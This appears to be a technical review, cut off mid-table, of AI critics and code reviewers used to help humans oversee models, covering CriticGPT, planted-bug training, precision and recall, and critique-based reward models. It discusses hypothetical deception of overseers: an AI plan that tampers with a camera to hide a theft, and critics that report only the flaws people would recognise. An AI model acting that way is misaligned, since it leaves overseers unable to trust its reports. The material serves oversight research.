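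One request was for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models picked the same answer as the experts. o3 pointed out that the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the better answer for its emoji and for stating in its heading that the adverts were under 100 characters. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, and o3-mini gave none.

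A reason that matches nothing on the experts' list can still describe a real flaw, so 40% is not the share of the models' reasons that were true. Human experts do not always agree on the flaw either. In Recchia and colleagues' hardest task, programmers looked for mistakes in arguments that reached the right conclusion about a piece of code. They found the mistake marked in the reference annotation only 26% of the time.

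### Flaws that may resist explanation

Better training can help only if the flaw can be put into words that people understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that this may not always be possible. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, but nothing in the video reveals it.

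Training the AI to answer questions about what is happening, using cases in which people know the truth, does not reliably solve the problem, because two different systems would pass. One reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ exactly when people are fooled, which the training cases exclude. A critic trained on human judgements of its critiques has a similar problem, because the training cannot distinguish stating every flaw it detects from stating only the flaws that people would recognise.

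People could try to learn enough to follow the AI's reasoning, perhaps with other AI systems as teachers, but Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining something may take far more resources than learning to predict it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and they think a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might be much more expensive to train. In the worst case, the AI's model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to human concepts such as a diamond or a robber. ARC, the research group that published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

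An overseer does not always need the full explanation. If the AI truthfully answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was still in the vault, people could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked. But they would have to trust that answer because they could not check it, whereas a critique is meant to be something the overseer can confirm.

Rewarding explanations could also push a model away from its best judgement. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model debating which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model may favour one word because of many small statistical patterns that it cannot describe, while there is a simple argument for a less likely word. If the judge rewards good arguments, the model may learn to defend the less likely word. A critic rewarded for convincing critiques could likewise learn to report the flaws that are easiest to explain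 and leave out more serious ones.

Saunders and colleagues list the assumption that problems can be put into words as a limitation of their work, and say that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them could remain large even after much effort to close it. A gap that persists after training would be hard to interpret, since it could come from flaws the model can't easily explain, from poor training, or from a discriminator that relies on cues that are not flaws.

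## Training critics to find real flaws without inventing others

CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function made a sound point about `startswith`. It also objected that the code opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing to them, and warned that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were. In another of their examples, it reviewed a short encryption program and reported at least one bug that did not exist.

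A false alarm is a claimed flaw that isn't real, and a nitpick is a real flaw too small to matter. Both waste the overseer's time, and a false alarm can also lead the overseer to reject a good answer.

### Why critics raise false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm or a nitpick. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. This would be expected if a critic's confidence varies between claims. Once it has made the claims it is confident in, any others it adds are closer to guesses, some of which are right.

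Two measures describe this trade-off:

- Precision is the share of the claimed flaws that are real.
- Recall is the share of the answer's real flaws that the critique names.

Suppose a program has four flaws. A critique that makes two claims, both true, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A critique that makes eight claims, of which three are true, has a precision of 38% and a recall of 75%. In practice nobody knows how many flaws a program has, so researchers usually measure recall on known bugs.

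Precision also depends on how common flaws are. A reviewer might reject 90% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it would reject 270 of those and 35 correct ones, so 11% of its rejections would be mistakes. If only 100 are faulty, it would reject 90 of those and 45 correct ones, and a third of its rejections would be mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimated that for real models reviewing short functions, this share is 12% when three in ten programs are faulty and 35% when one in ten is. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational product whose failures had become so rare that a false-alarm rate of 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber them. As models improve, their critics therefore have to become more accurate to keep the same share of their warnings correct.

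Asking for a critique can cause false alarms. In the study of short functions, reviewers raised fewer of them when the prompt asked only for a verdict than when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. But the effect may depend on whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested models on code that describes computer chips, got its largest improvement from asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

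### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The 2022 critics learned by imitating human critiques. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT by the same method as ChatGPT, with raters comparing critiques instead of answers. But a rater can't judge a critique well without knowing what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues expected raters to be swayed by style, to struggle with obscure claims and to overlook serious bugs that the critiques had also missed. Many answers would contain no serious bug, and critiques of those would teach the critic little.

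Their solution was to plant the bugs:

1. A rater takes code written by ChatGPT, edits it to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The rater runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. The critic should miss the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the planted bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same rater compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the rater's own description. The rater scores each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it names the planted bug, whether it misses any other severe problem, whether it contains a false alarm or a nitpick, and how good it is overall.
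4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, learns by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Whether a critique mentions a particular bug is nearly a factual question, and raters agreed on it much more often than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of the bug. If raters disagree at random, the reward model has to learn from contradictory labels. OpenAI also trained critics without any altered code, and these did much worse in automated tests, even on bugs that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the less consistent ratings had produced a worse reward model.

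Planting bugs has drawbacks too. Raters tended to score their own descriptions too generously. The planted bugs also differed from the mistakes that models make on their own, and the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rarely planted. Because most of the training code contained a planted bug, the critic had relatively little practice with code without serious flaws. That may have encouraged false alarms, although OpenAI did not test this.

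### Searching for a better critique

The trained critic tended to write short, cautious critiques. To get longer ones without filling them with invented problems, OpenAI added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on CriticGPT's format, in which every comment follows a quoted piece of the code:

1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to pick out some piece of code and comment on it. Generate n = 4 versions.
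2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
3. Remove the ending of each, add another opening marker so that the critic has to make a further comment, and generate four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the selection and continuation until there have been d = 4 rounds in total.
5. Choose the critique with the highest final score from all the rounds.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the next three produces 2 × 4 = 8, so the number of candidates is

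n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × 7 = 28.

The final score is

reward + λ × (number of quoted passages),

where λ sets how much the search favours length. Suppose one candidate makes two comments and has a reward of 1.0, and another makes five and has a reward of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

An operator can therefore trade precision for recall by changing one number, without retraining the critic. OpenAI tried four values of λ, which gave critiques with two to five quoted passages on average, and used a setting that gave four for most of its results. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but not very precise. Nobody knew which setting would be best for collecting training data, because OpenAI considered it too expensive to repeat the rating and training for each one.

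### What CriticGPT found

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with raters from the group that had helped train ChatGPT. The raters had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

On code with naturally occurring errors, other raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons. On code with planted bugs, they preferred it more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people making fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The reviewers were typical paid raters, and the researchers thought some people could surely beat the model.

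By a rough extrapolation, a model without training as a critic would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT did even without the search. (Pre-training is the initial, most general stage of training.) But CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs. On natural errors, CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT, though more precise. ChatGPT had also had more training. When OpenAI compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, CriticGPT was more comprehensive and more precise.

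CriticGPT produced fewer false alarms and nitpicks than ChatGPT but many more than people did. McAleese and colleagues described the rate as "still quite high", though it fell when people edited the critiques.

### From CriticGPT to a working code reviewer

In December 2025, Maja Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI described a code reviewer that the company had put into daily use. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time, while the newer reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Letting the newer reviewer see the whole codebase and run programs improved both precision and recall, and training it specifically in code review helped further.

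The reviewer still faces the trade-off. If its instructions tell it to report everything it can find, its recall is high and its precision low, and if they ask for only the most critical and certain problems, the reverse is true. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time and it then protects nobody. The reviewer aims to make the comments with the highest expected value, which is

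P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The table applies this rule to four imaginary comments, with all costs in minutes of a developer's time.

| Comment | Chance it is correct | Saved if correct | Checking | False alarm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident report of an ordinary bug | 90% | 120 | 10 | 20 | +96 |
| Doubtful report of an ordinary bug | 10% | 120 | 10 | 20 | −16 |
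| Doubtful report of data loss | 10% | 3,000 | 10 | 20 | +272 |
| Certain report of a typo in a private note | 100% | 1 | 2 | 20 | −1 |

The confident report has an expected value of 0.9 × 120 − 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 96. In general, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. That threshold is 21% for the ordinary bug but only 1% for the data loss, so a good reviewer should be much more willing to raise uncertain comments about severe bugs. The rule also implies that even a true comment isn't worth making when V is greater than S.

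Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. In a talk, Trębacz described several occasions of deciding that a comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that the reviewer had been right. If checking the ordinary bug took an hour, the comment would need a 57% chance of being correct.

Developers changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by people, and 46% of its comments on those written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment, put it off, or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. The lower figure for Codex could mean that the reviewer was less accurate on Codex's code or that people were less willing to revise it. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was about equally effective on both, but acknowledged that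 the two sets of code might not be comparable.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train a coding model. Catching mistakes matters more in training than avoiding false alarms, so the checks can be over-sensitive. They can also use extra information about what the task required. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes, because a coding model trained to pass an over-sensitive reviewer's checks might become too cautious and write code that is harder to review.

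### How well newer reviewers do

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested reviewers on bugs that developers had later fixed in open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked the reviewer to assess that pull request. Across 174 cases, the two best systems found 33% and 34% of the known bugs, and each found nearly half of the severe ones. These systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer leading models.

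These two systems were equally good at finding the known bugs, but the share of comments that were useful was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, had the opposite weakness. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by whether its comments were worth reading would have greatly overestimated the protection it gave. (A comment could count as useful if it reported some other real problem or suggested an improvement.)

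In the same tests, asking a model to criticise and revise its own review raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models. So precision and recall conflict when a reviewer only changes how much it reports, but revising the review can improve both.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared reviewers' comments with 1,505 reference comments. With Claude Opus 4.6, the coding tool Claude Code matched 23–29% of the reference comments, but only 7–8% of its own comments matched any of them. With the newer Claude Opus 4.8, 16% of its comments matched, but they covered only 13% of the reference comments. For OpenCodeReview's own system, 25–38% of comments matched, covering 12–20% of the reference comments. Before showing its comments, the system filters out only those that the code change directly contradicts, so it keeps comments about parts of the codebase that the filter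 can't see.

Such figures probably understate precision, because they count a comment as a mistake if it describes a real bug that is missing from the list. Company figures can overstate it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company's engineers had marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That percentage leaves out any false alarms that engineers ignored without marking.

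### Checking the critic's claims

Anthropic's system uses several agents to look for bugs, then verifies the reported bugs to filter out false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies the same division of labour to mathematical solutions. A proposer tries to find as many errors as possible, and a validator then examines each one. The design relies on a stated flaw often being easier to check than to find.

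Suppose a proposer makes ten claims, of which four are true, and a validator keeps 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. On average, it keeps 3.6 true claims and 1.2 false ones. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, but the validator discards a tenth of the real flaws that the proposer found.

A validator can also improve the critic's training. Shao and colleagues, whose verifier had been able to earn full reward while inventing flaws in a bad proof, changed its reward to

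R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The first factor checks that the critique has the required format. The second measures how close its score for the proof is to the experts' score, and the third measures whether the flaws it reports exist and justify that score. Because the reward multiplies these factors, a critique that matches the experts' score but invents flaws to support it earns little or nothing. If the reward added the factors instead, the verifier could still earn a good part of it by guessing the score.

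Shao and colleagues then used critiques and validators to label new proofs without human help. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and a majority of several validators had to confirm any reported flaws. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or full marks if no critique's flaws were confirmed. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or dropped them from the training data. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

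In programming, rewarding a model for code that passes its tests can make false alarms more common. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs and then gave them correct ones. Before this training, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, left only 31% of the correct programs unchanged. A reward based only on passing tests lowered this to 27%, presumably because needless edits didn't reduce the reward as long as the program still worked. A reward that also favoured precise edits raised it to 46%, although the training included no correct programs.

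A developer could instead reward the critic only for bugs it can demonstrate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) identifies a problem with such rewards in its study of logical proofs. An automatic checker can't distinguish a failed proof of a true statement from a bluff about a false one, so it has to give both the same reward. Likewise, a critic that suspects a real bug but writes a bad test for it would get the same reward as a critic that made the bug up.

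### Testing critics on known errors

The most direct way to test a critic is to give it answers whose errors experts have already marked. Recchia and colleagues built five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Marking errors takes a lot of expert time. In the medical dataset, two clinicians assessed each of 319 questions, with a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded these from their results because either the clinicians or the answer key could have been wrong.

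Many mathematics benchmarks ask only for the number of the first wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, used a standard score for this task. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the first error and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The formula penalises false alarms heavily. A critic that rejects everything has b = 0 and scores zero. One that finds 90% of the errors but accepts only 30% of the correct solutions scores 45%, well below the simple average of 60%.

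Yang and colleagues measured how much training could improve a small critic with seven billion parameters. They had a larger model critique each step in a solution, then write a second critique that checked the step in another way or looked for mistakes in the first critique. They merged the two into one long critique and kept only the merged critiques whose verdicts matched human labels. Training on about 4,500 of these raised the small critic's average score from 34% to 54%. Reinforcement learning on human-labelled solutions then raised it to 67%, above the 58% of GPT-4o, a much more capable general model at the time. However, a critic can correctly identify the step that contains an error and still explain the error badly.

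### Testing whether a critique leads to a correct answer

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *RealCritic* that grading critiques by their verdicts alone can be misleading. They had people read critiques from an earlier benchmark that graded this way. Of these critiques, 81% had a correct verdict, but nearly a third of those were of low quality.

One benchmark asks a model to criticise an answer and then correct it, and counts how often the final answer is right. Half of the original answers are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 55% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 66%. On graduate-level science questions GPT-4o scored only 31%, so it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. These models date from 2024, but the test shows when critiques damage correct answers, which a count of detected errors would miss.

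A correct final answer does not prove that the critique was good, because the model may have ignored the original answer and solved the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when a second model did the correcting. One of the critics they compared with their own often also wrote out the correct answer, so they reported its results separately. Their own critic raised the accuracy of a model ten times its size from 77% to 82% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its critiques led the model to correct 7% of the answers and to change 2% from right to wrong.

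### Testing critics on sound answers

If a critic objects to every answer, the fact that it objects doesn't help identify the flawed ones. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims, some valid and some containing an impossible number. All six models criticised every claim, so the useful measure was whether they named the actual flaw, which varied greatly.

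One claim reported a customer retention rate of about 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The usual formula gives an interval of about 3.5 points. Every model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. A marketing claim reported a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) smaller than the test could produce. The best model identified this flaw 23% of the time, and two never did. An overseer reading those two models' critiques would have found other objections to the claim, but not its most important flaw.

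Telling models what to look for did not solve the problem. In a related test, the models had to weigh the suspect claim against other sources. A checklist of the exact statistical checks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 rely much less on impossible statistics, but also much less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley saw the general pattern as blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4 was more selective. With the checklist, it relied much less on impossible statistics, while its reliance on valid ones barely changed.

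A test that uses only sound answers would miss the opposite mistake of praising a real flaw. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which examined reviews of instruction files for coding agents, describes a file that referred to a nonexistent directory. A human reviewer had objected to this, but the AI reviewer listed the file's description of the directories as a strength.

Artificial errors can also make critics look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial errors concealed how often reviewers missed real bugs, and it recommends testing on real defects where possible. This is another reason to be cautious about CriticGPT's results on planted bugs.

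Even on sound answers, the false-alarm rate depends on the type of objection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers clean copies of scientific papers and had a panel judge the flaws they reported. Among the leading systems, only 3% of general objections were clearly false, compared with 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections to the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut the total number of objections from 131 to 69, so the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%.

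## Do critiques help reward models resist misleading answers?

A reward model can also take a critique as input. Ordinary reward models score an answer without writing anything first, and they may learn to rely on features that often accompany good answers but do not make them good. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting among these. A wrong answer that is long and neatly formatted can then get a high score. A critique might prevent this by identifying the answer's errors before the reward model scores it.

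### Three designs

Researchers have combined critiques with judges in three main ways:

1. Another model writes the critique. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, asked a language model for a one-paragraph critique of each answer, added it to the end of the answer, and trained a reward model to score the combined text. The critic has to keep writing critiques for as long as the reward model is in use.
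2. The reward model writes its own critique and then gives a score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, attached a small scoring component to a language model that could still write text. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used the same arrangement for a system called Critic-RM, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) extended it to multimodal models.
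3. A generative judge writes a critique that ends in a verdict, with no separate scoring component. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes verdicts that give a mark, such as 3 out of 5, and verdicts that name the better of two answers. The judges in *EnGRICH* (2026) end their critiques with a choice between A and B, and the experimenters split each critique into single claims to compare with human reasons.

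*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that systems such as Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM use critiques mainly to improve the score. These critiques may not be much use to someone who wants to fix the answer.

### The ranking loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For a reward model without critiques, Ye and colleagues used

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y₊) − r_θ(x, y₋) − m)].

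Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the answer the rater preferred, and y₋ is the answer the rater rejected. The reward model's score is r_θ, where θ is the numbers in the model that training can adjust. The margin m is larger when the rater thought the preferred answer was clearly better. As before, σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. The logarithm is natural, and E is the average over all the preference pairs.

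When the margin m is 0, the loss for a pair is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. With a margin of 1, a 2-point lead gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training does more to widen the lead.

With critiques, the loss becomes

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y₊, c₊) − r_θ(x, y₋, c₋) − m)],

where c₊ and c₋ are the critiques of the preferred and the rejected answer. The critic sees one answer at a time and does not know which one the rater preferred. Nothing in this loss depends on whether a critique is true. The reward model learns to use critiques only as far as they help to predict the rater's choice, and it is free to ignore them.

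A reward model that writes its own critiques also has to learn to write. Ankner and colleagues therefore used

L = L_rank + λ × L_critique.

L_rank is the ranking loss with critiques, but without the margin. L_critique is low when the model assigns high probability to the words of the critiques it is trained on, and λ sets the weight of L_critique. A generative judge can be trained on a loss like L_critique alone, because its verdict is part of the text it generates.

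### Results with 5,000 preference pairs

Ye and colleagues trained their reward models on 5,000 preference pairs from conversations with a chatbot. Each pair was labelled by one rater, and in 87% of them the preferred answer was only "slightly better". Six models, ranging from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, wrote critiques. The reward models started from LLaMA2-7B, from a 35-billion-parameter model called Command, or from Command R, a version of Command trained further on data that included many preferences. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

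The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The test has four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

Adding critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy over the four sections from 50% to 58% for the reward model that started from LLaMA2-7B, and from 56% to 68% for the one that started from Command. For the one that started from Command R, the average rose only from 69% to 70%. That gain came entirely from Chat Hard, as its accuracy fell from 90% to 87% on Reasoning and by about a point each on Safety and Chat. On a separate set of 762 pairs labelled by people, its accuracy fell from 63% to 51%. Ye and colleagues suspected that critiques added little because Command R had already been trained on preferences.

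Poor critiques could make a reward model much less accurate. When LLaMA2-7B-Chat wrote the critiques for the reward model that started from LLaMA2-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to 39% on Safety and from 55% to 43% on Reasoning. In a small early trial, critiques written by people worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Is one critique worth 40 preference pairs?

Ye and colleagues also wrote that a high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs. To get this figure, they trained reward models without critiques on up to 200,000 pairs and looked for the point at which these matched the models trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques:

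- Critiques by Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat made 5,000 pairs worth about 62,000, or 12 ordinary pairs for each one.
- Critiques by Command R+, a larger model, made them worth about 90,000, or 18 for each one.
- With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, the reward model beat even the one trained on 200,000 pairs, and 200,000 divided by 5,000 is 40.

The last figure is a lower limit, because nobody trained a reward model without critiques on enough pairs to match the one with them. It applies to a pair with two critiques, so a single critique would be worth about 20 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a critique of every answer in the test, so the comparison is between a reward model working alone and one that gets help from a much stronger model each time it scores an answer. A developer who adopted this design would save on human labels but would have to pay for the critic throughout training.

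How much critiques help also depends on how much training data there already is. Critiques by Command R+ helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, and by about 200,000 pairs their overall advantage had nearly disappeared.

### Chat Hard and its misleading answers

Evidence about misleading answers comes mainly from Chat Hard. Its 456 pairs include trick questions and instructions that are easy to misread, and many of the worse answers have surface qualities that appeal to automated judges. The table shows the percentage of these pairs that each of Ye and colleagues' reward models got right.

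| Critic | Started from LLaMA2-7B | Started from Command | Started from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 65.6 | 67.3 | 75.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.3 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| Command R | 65.6 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Command R+ | 69.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0 | 79.6 | 82.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped all three reward models, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Of the 18 combinations of critic and starting model, 12 did better than the same model without critiques and six did worse. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, because two percentage points is only nine pairs. But the critic's quality clearly matters. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark for critiques, found that GPT-4 Turbo hardly ever wrote a poor one, while most of LLaMA2-70B-Chat's were poor.

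The results on the ordinary Chat section make these numbers harder to interpret. Without critiques, the three reward models preferred the better answer in 20%, 25% and 39% of the Chat pairs. A model that does so much worse than guessing must favour something that the worse answers have in common. If that was brevity or plainness, the same preference would have helped on Chat Hard, where the worse answers are often the attractive ones. Results with more training data fit this explanation. Accuracy on Chat reached 91% with 10,000 training pairs, and accuracy on Chat Hard fell as the training set grew.

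It fell less for reward models with critiques, which may be the paper's best evidence that critiques help against misleading answers. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also raised accuracy on Chat for two of the three starting models, so they did more than strengthen a preference for plain answers.

Chat Hard measures resistance to a fixed set of misleading answers, but a model in training changes its answers in response to the reward model's scores. Ye and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model. They assumed that a reward model with higher test accuracy would also be better for training.

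### Where the claim about robustness comes from

Ye and colleagues describe critiques as a known way to improve "interpretability during the model development process and robustness against adversarial examples", citing *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). *LLM Judges as Reward Models*, a web page by the company Atla, makes the same claim in almost the same words.

PandaLM is a judge model that compares two answers. Its developers wanted a cheap way to choose settings for training other models, and they trained it on 300,000 judgements by GPT-3.5. It writes its verdict first, then a short reason, then its own answer to the prompt. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't affect it, so reasons could only have helped during training.

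Wang and colleagues tested whether the written reasons helped. When PandaLM was trained only on verdicts, it agreed with human labels on 47% of 999 test pairs, compared with 59% for the full version. But the full version was also trained on the extra answers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reasons. The verdict-only version may also have failed to learn the task, because a judge that always chose the second answer would have scored 47% too (people preferred that answer in 472 pairs).

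Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM's robustness on questions about law and biomedicine, which were outside the subjects it had trained on. The smaller version matched GPT-4's verdicts, which they treated as correct, 47% to 62% of the time, and the larger version did so 66% to 77% of the time. None of these tests used answers designed to mislead a judge, and none compared PandaLM with a version that gave no reasons. Wang and colleagues also argued that a written verdict is easier to understand than a similarity score, but they did not test whether the reasons explained the verdicts.

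The citation therefore doesn't support the claim about adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues' own results on Chat Hard are better evidence for it than the paper they cite.

### Better reasoning or a stronger teacher?

GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the critiques, was much stronger than any of the reward models that read them. If a critique says that an answer is wrong, a reward model can lower the score without understanding why the answer is wrong. The gains might therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a grade from GPT-4 Turbo without an explanation might have worked just as well.

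Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to mark every test answer from 0 to 10 and counted a pair as correct if the better answer got the higher mark. Command R+ was right on 28% of the Chat Hard pairs and 7% of the Reasoning pairs. Reward models that read its critiques were right on 70% to 77% of the Chat Hard pairs and 70% to 81% of the Reasoning pairs. Ye and colleagues concluded that critiques do more than pass on knowledge.

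However, a score of 7% is far worse than guessing, and Ye and colleagues found that many of the errors were ties, where Command R+ had given both answers the same mark and the test counted this as a mistake. A scale with only 11 marks can hide a difference that the model can detect. If every error on Reasoning had been a tie, breaking the ties at random would have raised the score from 7% to 53%. When Command R+ wrote a critique before giving a mark, its score on Reasoning rose to 37%, partly because there were fewer ties. Ye and colleagues did not run this control with GPT-4 Turbo, whose critiques had produced the largest gains.

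Yu and colleagues partly fill the gap by reporting the accuracy of the same version of GPT-4 Turbo when it sees both answers and picks one. The table compares this with the accuracy of the reward models that read its critiques.

| Section | GPT-4 Turbo choosing directly | Reward models reading its critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3 | 24.5 to 38.3 |
| Chat Hard | 74.3 | 70.0 to 82.5 |
| Safety | 86.9 | 62.7 to 74.1 |
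| Reasoning | 87.6 | 75.0 to 87.1 |

On three of the four sections, GPT-4 Turbo did better than every reward model it had helped, so knowledge passed on from GPT-4 Turbo could explain those gains. On the fourth, Chat Hard, two of the three reward models beat GPT-4 Turbo. Their odd preference for the worse answers on Chat may explain part of that lead.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

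A reward model that writes its own critiques gets no help from a stronger model when it gives a score, but it may still have had help in training. Ankner and colleagues trained Critique-out-Loud in three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, critiques both answers in each preference pair. The reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's.
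3. The reward model learns to score answers with its own critiques in view, while it continues to practise writing them.

Skipping the second step lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.6 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 3.0 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. A reward model that learns to score using excellent critiques is badly prepared to score using the weaker ones it will write itself.

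Compared with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs, Critique-out-Loud raised average accuracy by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger. Accuracy also rose on Chat Hard, but only to about 45% for the smaller model, which is worse than guessing, and about 58% for the larger. When the reward models picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, Critique-out-Loud's choices beat a strong model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary models' choices did, by 1.8 and 0.9 points. Llama-3.1-405B judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels and critiques for training, so the gains may partly reflect closer agreement with that model.

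One of the paper's examples shows that a reward model can rank two answers correctly even when its critique of one is wrong. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but the rejected answer has a sign error and gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique of the rejected answer missed the error and stated that −1 was the only valid solution. The model still gave that answer the lower score. The score must have depended on something other than that statement, so it is unclear how far such critiques explain the scores.

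Critic-RM does not rely on a stronger teacher model. Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write ten critiques of each answer, each with a rating from 1 to 10. They kept a preference pair only if the answer that people preferred had the higher average rating. The same model then either summarised each answer's critiques or ranked them so that only the best two stayed in the training data. Finally, they trained this model as the reward model, starting with writing critiques and gradually shifting towards scoring answers.

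They also rebuilt the other designs with the same starting model and training data, so theirs is the fairest comparison of the five reward models in the table. The figures are percentages of RewardBench pairs.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 98.3 | 74.5 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
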